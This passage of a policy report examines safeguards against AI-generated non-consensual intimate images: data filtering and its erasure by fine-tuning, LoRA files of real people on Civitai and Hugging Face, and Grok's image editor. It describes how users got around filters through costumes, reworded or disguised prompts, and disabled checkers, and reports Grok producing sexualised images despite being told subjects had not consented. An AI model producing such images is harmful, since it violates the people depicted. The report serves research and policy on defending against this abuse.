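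The watermark has little visible effect on images, but it does nothing to prevent non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). If everybody downloads the same weights, it identifies only the model, not the user. A maker could give each business customer a decoder with a different watermark and trace images to that customer, but this is impractical for a public download. Because the decoder comes with the weights, users can also retrain or replace it.

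Licences do not reduce image quality. Users must share contact details and agree to a non-commercial licence and an acceptable-use policy before downloading FLUX.2 [dev], a large open-weight model, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* page on Hugging Face. The company says in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that the licences for its most capable open-weight models prohibit unlawful use and require filters when the model runs. An anonymous user at home has much less reason to comply than an identifiable business does.

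The company released the smallest FLUX.2 models, with 4 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits commercial use and does not require users to run a filter. So the models that are easiest to run on a home computer carry the weakest contractual safeguards, and their protection depends almost entirely on what is in the weights. NVIDIA's developer page for one of these models, *flux.2-klein-4b*, advises additional testing for the particular product before deployment.

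### What developers do before release now

Black Forest Labs has described its safeguards for FLUX.2 in some detail. Before training, it filters several categories of nude and pornographic material out of the data, and it works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known CSAM. After training, it fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress NCII and CSAM in pictures made from text and in edits of uploaded photographs. It supplies filters with the open weights, runs its own filters on its hosted services, and looks for abuse after release.

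It also hired Cinder, an outside company, to test five FLUX.2 models before release and to run the same tests on rival open-weight models. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts. Some asked directly for forbidden images, while others disguised the request or asked the model to undress a person in a photograph. Human reviewers classified the results.

According to Black Forest Labs, its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including those from Alibaba (which makes Qwen-Image), Tencent and ByteDance. Its post-training measures reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the same models. The smaller models did best. Further tests suggested that ordinary moderation in a finished product could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities.

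The comparison with rivals is useful evidence about marginal risk. But Black Forest Labs paid for the test and published only relative rates, so a reader can't tell how often the best model failed. The test also didn't measure what happens after fine-tuning. The company says it expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing power that an attacker needs. Given the results for erasure, that expectation needs to be tested separately.

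Outsiders can check even less of the data filtering. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how much developers disclose, found no list of data sources and no training code for FLUX.2. The EU AI Act required a public summary for the newer FLUX 3. In that summary, *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Black Forest Labs reports more than a billion training images and describes its image, audio and video data as "safety-filtered". On illegal content, the company says it uses "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering" and refers readers to its policy. It gives no threshold, detection rate or estimate of what remained.

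Open-weight image models overall do not seem to be getting safer by default. Friedrich and colleagues gave the same prompts to 17 models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and the share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Nudity stayed roughly flat while self-harm and hate rose, which would fit with developers filtering sexual material and paying less attention to the rest. Newer models also produce more realistic pictures, which alone can cause classifiers to flag more of them.

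### Whether data filtering lasts

Of the four tests (sight, control, coverage and durability), the maker of an open-weight model fails the first two once the weights are public, because it can no longer see how people use the model or stop them. It can still ask websites to take down abusive versions, but the websites decide whether to do so. Coverage could be wide, since one release can supply thousands of apps and private users. However, anyone who finds a new model too restrictive can keep using an older one, and Stable Diffusion 1 remained available after version 2 came out.

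Friedrich and colleagues argue that measures taken during training are more durable for open-weight models, because users can remove anything that runs beside the model. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives these models no protection, because a fine-tuner can put the missing material back. Both can be right, because filtering may be harder to undo than a separate checker and still not stop a determined person.

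Creţu and colleagues make the second question precise. Let t₁ be the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ the time to generate and judge one picture, and Q the number of attempts needed for a likely success. A safeguard is adequate if t₁ + t₂Q is at least as long as a limit the developer chooses, for example 20 years. For a hosted model that users cannot retrain, t₁ is zero, so Q has to be very large. At ten seconds a picture, 20 years allows more than 60 million attempts, whereas a likely success with the filtered models in their experiment took at most 12. For open weights, t₁ has to be large, ideally close to the time needed to train a model from scratch.

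Fine-tuning a filtered model currently takes very little time. In one experiment, it took 16 minutes on a single graphics processor. After fine-tuning, one of the two filtered models needed no more prompts than its unfiltered counterpart to produce a child wearing glasses, and the other needed one more. The children still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models. For models adapted to depict one particular child, the filter made no significant difference.

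Better detection would not solve this. Creţu and colleagues simulated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character that appeared only after the model's release. No prompt produced the character. After the model was fine-tuned on 200 pictures of it, 87 out of 100 generated images showed the character wearing glasses, a combination that the fine-tuner wanted and the original model could not have learned.

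Fine-tuners can undo much of the benefit of filtering training data without meaning to. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a collection of attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe. Unsafe output from the fully filtered model rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. It rose less for the models trained on unsafe images, by 4.4 to 6.0 points. By these figures, the filtered model's advantage over the one trained on the unfiltered collection shrank from about 4 points to at most 1.3.

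Filtering sexual content out of the training data is still worth requiring, because it costs little and protects people in the many cases where nobody retrains the model. An app developer who runs a downloaded model unchanged and without a checker will give customers fewer ways to make abusive pictures if the maker filtered the data. The case for removing all children from the data is weaker, because detectors also discard many pictures without children and miss enough pictures of children for the model to learn from.

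If a model's training data has been filtered, someone who wants to restore the missing content by fine-tuning needs suitable pictures, some skill and less than an hour of computing. For adult nudity, the pictures are lawful and plentiful. The work may deter someone acting on impulse, but only one person has to do it before sharing the result as a LoRA file.

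## Fine-tuned models and the sites that host them

Once someone has trained a LoRA of a real person, the damage depends largely on how easily others can find the file. The fine-tuner decides whether to make and publish it, and the site decides whether to host it.

### How a LoRA works

A neural network stores what it has learned in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number, so the result takes up as much space as the original model. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original matrix W alone and trains a correction to it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method for language models. In use, W becomes

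W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The fine-tuner chooses the rank r, which is usually far smaller than d and k.

Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so it contains a million numbers. With r = 8, B and A have 8,000 numbers each, so the fine-tuner trains and stores 16,000 numbers, or 1.6 percent as many as W contains. For a model with 200 such matrices, at two bytes per number, the LoRA takes up 6.4 megabytes, while the full matrices take up 400 megabytes.

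The product BA still has a million entries and can alter every number in W, but each of its columns is a mixture of the same eight columns of B. Eight columns seem to be enough to add one person's face, presumably because the base model can already draw bodies, clothes and lighting. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

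A LoRA does nothing without its base model, but a user can add several LoRAs to the same model. If one was trained on a woman's face and another on a sexual pose, the weight matrix becomes W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. The person who uploaded the face LoRA may have shown only ordinary portraits. A fine-tuner can also calculate W + BA once and publish the result as a complete model, which leaves no separate LoRA for a site to find.

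### How many models depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), covers every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were LoRAs. Some uploaders had needed only about 20 pictures to make a model, and according to one tutorial, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory could produce results in 15 minutes.

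The tag covered people other than film stars. More than a thousand of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux. They left out rarely downloaded models and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 to see which were meant to depict a real person.

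| Base model | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The comparison between sites is rough because the Civitai figures cover only LoRAs. About 96 percent of the models of real people depicted women, judging by their names.

It is harder to tell how many were meant for sexual images. Among the "Celebrity" models, 14.5 percent had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, and download figures can't show how many images each user made.

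People who can't train a LoRA can pay someone else to do it. Civitai's "bounties" let users offer a reward for a model or an image. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025, most of them for LoRAs. Of these, 323 were for depictions of real people, including 289 for depictions of women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual. Rewards for sexual requests of all kinds averaged $6, although some requesters also paid people outside the system.

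Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, give a newer count covering eight hosting sites up to May 2026. They found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that at least one major site restricts, mostly sexual content. Only 935 advertised the likeness of a real person. They searched for 99 keywords such as "nudify" instead of collecting everything under a celebrity tag, so the lower figure doesn't show a fall from the earlier 34,439. A model named after an actress, with no suspicious words in its description, could easily be missing from their count.

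### What a hosting site can check

A site first needs a rule about which files to refuse. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes three possible grounds for refusal: the uploader's intention, misuse that has already happened, and misuse that is likely. Intention is the easiest to assess, since titles and descriptions often reveal it. Past misuse is harder to assess because it usually happens on other people's computers, and predicting misuse takes expertise that a small site may lack.

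A LoRA of a real person can make both a harmless portrait and a nude, so people can dispute whether it breaks a rule about intention. A site can avoid that dispute by banning all likenesses of real people or, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest, by requiring evidence of the person's consent before publishing the file. Either way, someone has to notice that the model depicts a real person.

Scanning names, tags and sample images takes the least effort of any way to spot models built for misuse. It works fairly well because an uploader who wants downloads has to let users know whom the model depicts. It works less well against people who share a code name in a private group. Wang and colleagues found 66 models whose names disguised a sensitive word, for example as "P_or_n".

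A site can also load the file and check what it produces. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of their models this way and had another AI model rate the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The average was 3.42 when the prompt matched the model's advertised purpose and 3.07 for the unmodified base models. Adding trigger words, which activate what a model has learned, raised the first average to 3.49. The gap between specialised and base models is too small for harmfulness scores alone to tell them apart reliably, and for a LoRA of a person the site would also have to recognise the face. Research on inspecting the files is recent. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) covers content that uploaders don't mention, and *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) covers tracing where a file came from.

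**Gating** means users must log in, accept terms or give contact details before downloading a model. Hugging Face lets uploaders gate their own models, but this is of little use when the uploader is the one sharing a harmful model. Gorwa and Veale point out that hosting sites don't verify the contact details, so gating may be more for show than for preventing abuse.

**Removal on notice** depends on the person depicted finding out that the file exists. After it is removed, someone else may upload it again. GitHub, a site for sharing software, removed copies of the undressing program DeepNude in 2019, but Gorwa and Veale still found several there in late 2023.

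To enforce a **ban on re-uploads**, a site can keep a hash of each removed file (a short code calculated from its contents) and reject any new file with the same hash. Changing a single number in the LoRA produces a different hash, so the check is easy to evade, but it might still catch many re-uploads for now. Wang and colleagues found two Hugging Face collections with the same 9,982 file names, which suggests that people who copy files in bulk don't alter them. The researchers recommend that sites share hashes of the models they remove.

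### Civitai's rules and the payment firms

Civitai opened with almost no moderation. According to Gorwa and Veale, its staff told users that they were not lawyers and had copied the site's terms from a standard hosting agreement. In mid-2023 the site published more detailed rules, which banned images of real people in a "mature or suggestive context" and required clothing to meet a "conservative high school dress code". Software scanned every uploaded image, and moderators reviewed new images from models marked as depicting a real person, but the site relied on uploaders to mark those models.

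These rules restricted the pictures on display but allowed the models themselves. A LoRA of a real woman could stay on the site as long as its sample images were modest, even if its description hinted at sexual use. One uploader wrote that a model of an adult performer tended to produce explicit pictures because of its training data.

Civitai introduced bounties in the autumn of 2023. *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People*, a report by the technology news site 404 Media, found a bounty for a deepfake of someone with no significant public presence online. After another 404 Media investigation, Civitai stopped its own image generator from accepting prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. The change did not affect anyone who had already downloaded a model. In April 2024, the site added private storage, called Vault, that let users keep models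 after they were deleted from the public pages.

In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that they continued. A notice saying that only non-sexual images were allowed appeared on 86 percent of the non-sexual bounties for real people, but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones.

The site enforced some other rules more actively. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to generate CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models meant to generate photorealistic images of children.

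Payment firms caused the larger change. A payment processor connects a business to card networks such as Visa and Mastercard and must apply the networks' rules to its customers. In April 2025, under pressure from processors, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped users from earning money with likenesses of real people and made such content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor, and from 23 May users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for Buzz, the site's currency, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

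That same week Civitai banned models and images of real people. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), covered celebrities and private individuals, in any context and at any rating. Civitai said it had to finish the removals that week to continue talks with specialist payment firms. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that the site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, and that automated checks can't recognise people who aren't well known.

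Tensor.Art, another hosting site, restricted sexual and celebrity models in July 2025, also because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. In October, Civitai (2025) announced card payments on a separate site, Civitai Green, which allows only non-sexual content.

The site banned the models within days of losing card payments, after two years of criticism had led only to rules about sample images. Payment firms could put the same pressure on nudify sites. But these firms are concerned with their own risk, and the ban they prompted also removed harmless portraits, satire and models that people had made of themselves.

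### What happened to the removed files

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to Zurich researchers cited in the article. This suggests that roughly a tenth reappeared on Hugging Face, though neither number is exact and people may have kept many more in private.

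CivArchive helps people find the files again by listing models from other sites with links to the files. It publishes no content policy or removal procedure. Wang and colleagues identified 8,318 models there, of which 997 were still accessible after Civitai had removed them. These include all kinds of restricted content, not only depictions of real people.

Wang and colleagues also describe a sudden migration to CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Since CivArchive copies listings from other sites, the jump may partly reflect a bulk import rather than thousands of uploaders deciding to leave. The number of new restricted models on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

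The ban probably still made abuse less convenient. Before it, a user could search one popular site for a woman's name, look at samples and download the file. Afterwards, the user had to know about an archive. Nobody has measured whether fewer people made fake nudes as a result.

### Hugging Face's rules and practice

Hugging Face began with even fewer rules than Civitai. Its first terms of service, from 2021, required little more than that content be lawful and not misleading. In June 2022 a user uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a forum known for racist abuse. The company first planned to keep it available, with warnings and no option to try it in a browser, but then blocked access completely.

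By mid-2023 Hugging Face's policy prohibited sexual content created without the explicit consent of the people represented, and any content published without such consent. This policy was stricter than Civitai's, which still allowed non-sexual models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues found nothing about consent in the descriptions of the models they examined, so the 197 models of real people on Hugging Face probably all broke its rules.

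Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report violations, which works poorly when files aren't described. Wang and colleagues traced CivArchive's links to 942 collections there, uploaded by only 424 accounts, and 80 percent of the collections had no description or an empty one. A person searching Hugging Face for her own name might find nothing, while CivArchive's users could follow a link straight to the file. A company valued at several billion dollars could manage to review those 424 accounts.

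Hugging Face also removes models that violate a licence, which gives the maker of a base model some influence after release over LoRAs built on it. Gorwa and Veale are sceptical because many licences use terms that are hard to apply, such as a ban on undeclared "realistic" depictions of people, and the site has to interpret them. A ban on political activities can suppress satire as easily as abuse. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing because the licence for the underlying software contained such a ban.

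### Whether the fine-tuner or the site can prevent misuse

The fine-tuner is best placed to recognize misuse. Anyone who collects 20 photographs of a woman to train a LoRA knows whom it will depict, and usually knows whether she agreed. The fine-tuner also has complete control over the model until it is published, and can choose not to train it at all. After publication, deleting the original doesn't remove other people's copies.

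The fine-tuner is often the person the safeguard is meant to stop. Of the 1,141 complete models that Wang and colleagues collected, only 45 came with the standard output checker, and the descriptions of eight of those 45 explained how to turn it off. EU law can treat some fine-tuners as providers. A duty to obtain consent would suit an identifiable company that trains models for customers, but it would do little about an anonymous account.

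The 34,439 "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while half of the accounts had uploaded only one. Banning the most active accounts would remove many files quickly, but it wouldn't affect someone who trains a LoRA of a former partner at home and never uploads it.

Fine-tuners who sell their work are easier to find. Wang and colleagues traced 668 models, mostly of pornography and fictional characters, to an operation that had completed 914 paid commissions. Such sales leave payment records, so a court may be able to identify the seller even if the hosting site can't.

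A hosting site can see the file, its description, the samples and the account behind it, but not the pictures that people make after downloading it. It can refuse or remove a file and close an account, but it can't control copies that people have already downloaded. By the time it removes a popular LoRA after a complaint, there may be thousands of these. Checks before publication are therefore much more valuable than quick removal, and a site could hold back any model that appears to depict a real person until the uploader proves that the person consented.

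A hosting site's safeguards are only moderately durable, since a user can't switch off its checks but can take the model file elsewhere. Coverage was high while most people looked for models on Civitai, and fell as the files spread. Sites are much easier to hold liable than most fine-tuners. Civitai and Hugging Face are known companies with investors, and Australia and California have put legal duties on hosting sites. A strict rule for large sites will leave out some smaller ones, such as CivArchive.

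Companies that run models for customers can also keep using a removed file. Wang and colleagues found that two API providers offered 3,930 of the restricted models, most of which came from Civitai and CivArchive.

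## Controls on image models run as a service

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can check every request and change the checks overnight for all its users, or it can choose not to. Grok, xAI's chatbot, is the best-documented case of both choices, because several groups counted the images it produced before and after xAI restricted it.

### One request, from login to suspension

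Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague in office clothes and asks to see her in underwear.

The operator can start with account controls, such as requiring a login, a phone number or a payment card, and capping the number of pictures per day. A card links the account to a name and makes it harder for a suspended user to come back, though none of these controls reveals what the user wants.

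Next the operator screens the prompt and the photograph. A list of banned words is inexpensive but easy to evade, so operators can also use software that scores the meaning of the whole request. They can compare the photograph's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and estimate whether the person is nude or looks under eighteen. They have to judge the text and pictures together, because a user can attach one photo of a woman and another of a costume and ask for a swap, and each of the three may look harmless on its own. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) found that 28 percent of the sexualised requests in its sample of Grok conversations asked for a specific costume, typically by attaching a picture of it.

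The model itself may then refuse the request. In some services, a language model reads the request and instructs the image generator. The developer can train the language model to refuse and, separately, train the generator to avoid producing nudity. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics, calls this training "moderating behavior" and real-time filtering "moderating content". The operator can adjust a filter in hours, while retraining a model takes longer.

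Another filter checks the finished picture before the user receives it and can catch requests whose wording got past the first filter. It works better if it can also compare the picture with the photo the user uploaded, because a picture of a woman in swimwear may be a holiday photo with a new background, or it may have been made from a portrait of her in a suit.

If a picture passes the operator's checks, the operator can add metadata or a hidden watermark showing where it came from, and log the prompt, the pictures and the account. These steps don't stop the first abusive picture, but they help reviewers find the account and suspend it before it makes many more.

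A hypothetical example shows why suspending accounts matters. Suppose three checks each miss 20 percent of abusive requests and wrongly stop 1 percent of innocent ones. If their errors are independent, an abusive request gets through all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, and an innocent one is stopped with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. A user who can try 100 times still has a 55 percent chance of at least one success. If the operator suspends the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 4 percent. Real checks do worse because their errors coincide. For example, a request for a leotard may get past all three.

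### Requests that arrive through another company's app

When the request comes through an app, the operator can still screen the text and the pictures, but it usually doesn't know who the user is, how the developer advertises the app, or whether the person in the photograph consented. The developer, rather than the user, may also have written the text. For example, an app for trying on clothes can send the same prompt every time and change only the pictures.

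A suspicious pattern of repeated use is also harder to spot when requests come through a developer's app. If someone uploads forty women's faces in one evening, the uploads stand out on a personal account, but in an app that sends 50,000 requests a day they make up only 0.08 percent of the developer's traffic.

The developer can send a code for each end user with every request, so the operator can see which requests came from the same person without learning the person's name. But the operator depends on the developer to send the codes honestly, and a developer who profits from abuse could send a new code with each request.

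Operators otherwise rely on contracts, and some let developers adjust the filters. OpenAI, Google and Black Forest Labs all prohibit NCII in their usage policies, which bind developers too. In 2025 OpenAI's image API accepted an optional end-user identifier and offered a choice between standard and less restrictive filtering. Google's API for its Imagen models let developers exclude people from images or allow only adults, and its terms barred apps aimed at under-18s. Black Forest Labs offered a filter scale from 0, the strictest, to 6. Adjustable filters make sense for a medical publisher or a lingerie shop, but they leave part of the decision to the developer, whose purpose the operator can't see. An operator could reserve the looser settings for developers it has vetted.

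### What Grok's image editor allowed

xAI owns X as well as Grok, and X users could tag the chatbot in any public conversation and receive an answer there. In August 2025 xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" to the separate Grok website, which allowed adult content including full nudity. In December it let X users edit pictures that other people had posted, with one click.

Fontana and colleagues contrast this with the earlier process, in which a user making and spreading a sexual fake had to find a tool, obtain a photograph of the target, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere. On X the photograph was often already there, and the finished picture appeared as a public reply, so screening the output was the last chance to act before publication.

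*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics' first report on the case, examined 50,000 posts that tagged Grok for any purpose. Most were replies, and 97.5 percent of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. AI Forensics says simple requests were enough to get sexualised pictures.

Elon Musk, who controls both companies, said on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. His statement put the responsibility on users and did not change the filter.

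### Counting the pictures

Use of Grok to make images rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. In the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 pictures from the chatbot's account in the nine days before he shared it and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then on. They used two AI models to find sexual images of women among 525,000 of the pictures, and checked a selection by hand.

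The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used a random sample of 20,000 and a wider definition that covered men, children and anyone in swimwear. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher who followed the account for 24 hours.

| Count | Period | What it included | Share of pictures | Estimated number |
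|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | No total |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised people of any age, including in swimwear | 65% | 3.0 million |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" pictures | 85% | 6,700 an hour |

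The differences come partly from the definitions. The volumes also differ. Oh's figures imply about 7,900 pictures of all kinds an hour, while the *Times* total averages about 20,000. Oh covered only one day, and none of the groups had X's own records. The total was probably in the millions, but the estimates are too rough to support a second digit.

None of these counts measured consent. The Center did not see the prompts or the original photographs, so its count of three million may include images of invented people and of adults who asked for pictures of themselves.

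The Center's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised pictures of children is scaled up from 101 in its sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes them as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The count doesn't fully support that description, because the Center's definition includes swimwear and some of the pictures may fall outside the legal category. Even so, the sample leaves little doubt that Grok produced thousands of sexualised pictures of children.

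For comparison with Grok, Oh also measured the five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes, which averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. The comparison probably misses apps that return pictures privately, but it suggests that a mainstream service with weak filters can produce far more of these images than specialist sites.

### The restrictions, in order

X imposed the first restriction on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), limiting picture requests through the @Grok account to paying subscribers. According to Gizmodo, X presented this as a way to hold abusers accountable. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22 percent of the pictures before the change and virtually all of them after it, and objected that X had "monetized the restriction". If subscribers had kept requesting the same kinds of pictures at the same rate, the total would have fallen by almost four-fifths,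 but the remaining pictures would have been no less sexual.

By 13 or 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10 percent. The drop came around the time of the second announcement, possibly before it, so xAI may have tightened the filters before announcing the change.

On 14 January X said that the @Grok account would no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". DW reported that the rule also applied to subscribers. X also said it would block some pictures in places where they were illegal. Gizmodo noticed that the rules differed depending on whether users tagged the account or opened the Grok tab on X. Conger and colleagues found that the rules did not extend to the separate Grok app and website.

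Regulators had begun to act by then. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, the European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve documents about Grok, and on 12 January Ofcom opened an investigation while Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. Their influence is hard to separate from that of the press, but X had left the editor open to everyone for about ten days after its use took off. Once the company acted, the pictures changed within a week, which the maker of an open-weight model could not have achieved.

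X had a commercial reason to delay restricting the editor, not a technical one. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the pictures, whose contribution to that record is unclear. No outside app developer or model supplier was involved in providing the editor to users.

### Whether the restrictions held

The controls worked best against the exact request that had caused the scandal. Soon after 14 January, Conger and colleagues found that the public account had mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

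Nine Reuters reporters ran a more systematic test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. They uploaded photographs of themselves and each other clothed, and asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions. Everyone pictured had consented, but in many prompts the reporters wrote that the person had not.

| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised pictures produced |
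|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27 to 28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successes in the first round, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had written that they would use the picture to degrade the person. An operator usually can't tell whether somebody consented, but here the user had told the service that the person did not, and it produced the picture anyway. With so few prompts, the lower rate in the second round could be due to chance. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so the test does not show whether the service would have produced it.

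Fontana and colleagues later studied ordinary use. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected two million public Grok conversations, of which about 50,000 contained a generated picture they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged possible cases, and one person reviewed each. In 1,526 of the conversations with retrievable pictures, or 3.05 percent, a user had asked for and received an intimate image of a real person.

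This is much lower than the 53 percent in December, but the two figures measure different things. Bouchaud counted anybody in minimal attire, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and a matching result. They also had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose pictures had disappeared, some perhaps because X had removed them. If all of those had been abusive, the rate would have been 5.8 percent. Fontana and colleagues' rate also doesn't measure how often the filter failed, because it doesn't include the abusive requests Grok refused.

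The requests in the study suggest that users adapted by asking for other kinds of revealing clothing. Only 5 percent asked specifically for swimwear, the garment X had named in its rule, while 28 percent wanted a particular costume, often a bunny or maid outfit, and 15 percent wanted the clothing see-through or made of a different material. A filter built around one garment would be expected to have this effect, but without the same breakdown for December, nobody can be sure that the bikini rule caused it.

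Suspending repeat users might have achieved more than a better filter. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of them accounted for a fifth of the total, or about 34 pictures each. The 170 repeat users, including these nine, accounted for 56 percent. They posted publicly from logged-in accounts, many of them presumably paying, so xAI could have found them without new technology. Suspending each repeat user after the first case would have prevented roughly 690 of the pictures, assuming they didn't open new accounts.

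In June WIRED still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women made with Grok Imagine, xAI's separate picture and video tool. Users had described the scenes in veiled terms, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. It adds that Canada's privacy commissioner reached a preliminary view that xAI may have broken the law by not building in safeguards from the start, and had not yet seen evidence that the new safeguards worked. In November two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the pictures, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

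### How other hosted models did

In January, Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every one. So the filters Grok lacked were already in commercial use. If each rival received 55 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, and the testers made no effort to disguise their requests.

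Disguised requests are harder to stop. In October 2026 security researchers reported a method that fairly consistently gets nude pictures past the filters on recent OpenAI and Google image models, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). The two findings are compatible because a filter can turn away nearly everyone who asks openly, as most of Grok's users did in December, and still fail against someone who has read how to get around it.

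Black Forest Labs also filters requests to its hosted models, but the relative rates it published from its outside tests can't be compared with the Reuters results.

Deciding what the filter should protect is also difficult. *Unveiled by a Prompt* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 the *Guardian* asked several chatbots to remove a hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini first refused, saying it could not remove clothing or head coverings without consent, but produced the picture when the reporter asked for a more "western" look. ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a dress, although Grok offered a version that might show underwear.

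These were a few prompts from one reporter, but they show that the filters screen for exposed skin. For a woman who wears a hijab, a picture with her hair uncovered may be a serious violation, as AI Forensics had pointed out in January. Gemini's stated rule came closer to protecting her, but a reworded request for the same edit got past it.

### Innocent requests that a filter blocks

A strict filter may also block a swimwear catalogue, a figure drawing or a family's beach photo. Operators and journalists tend to measure what filters miss, so there is much less evidence about false refusals.

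The study by Fontana and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often a filter would block pictures by mistake. The AI model they used to find cases of abuse missed few, but the reviewer rejected 1,117 of the 2,643 conversations it flagged. The rejected conversations were only 2.3 percent of all conversations without a confirmed case, but 42 percent of those flagged. An operator that used the same model as a filter would have blocked about three acceptable or doubtful pictures for every four abusive ones. Some of the rejected conversations may have contained an abusive request that Grok did not carry out, so the true number of mistaken blocks could be lower.

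Human judgment is also inexact. Three of the researchers judged 200 conversations and sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or whether it showed a real person.

The share of blocked pictures that are safe depends heavily on who uses the service. The nudity detectors in Alam and colleagues' comparison missed 10 percent of unsafe pictures and flagged 12 percent of safe ones. At those rates, if 3 percent of requests are abusive, four in five blocked pictures will be safe. If half are abusive, as may have been roughly true of Grok's editor at its worst, about one in eight will be. An operator can therefore justify a much stricter filter when a large share of requests are abusive, and can loosen it later.

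Refusing all edits that undress or sexualise a real person also seems to block few legitimate requests. Users presented the person in the photograph as themselves in only 57 of the 1,526 requests that Grok fulfilled. Even if all 57 were telling the truth, a blanket refusal would have blocked about 26 requests for pictures of somebody else for each request from a user who wanted one of themselves.

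## Consent checks in voice cloning services

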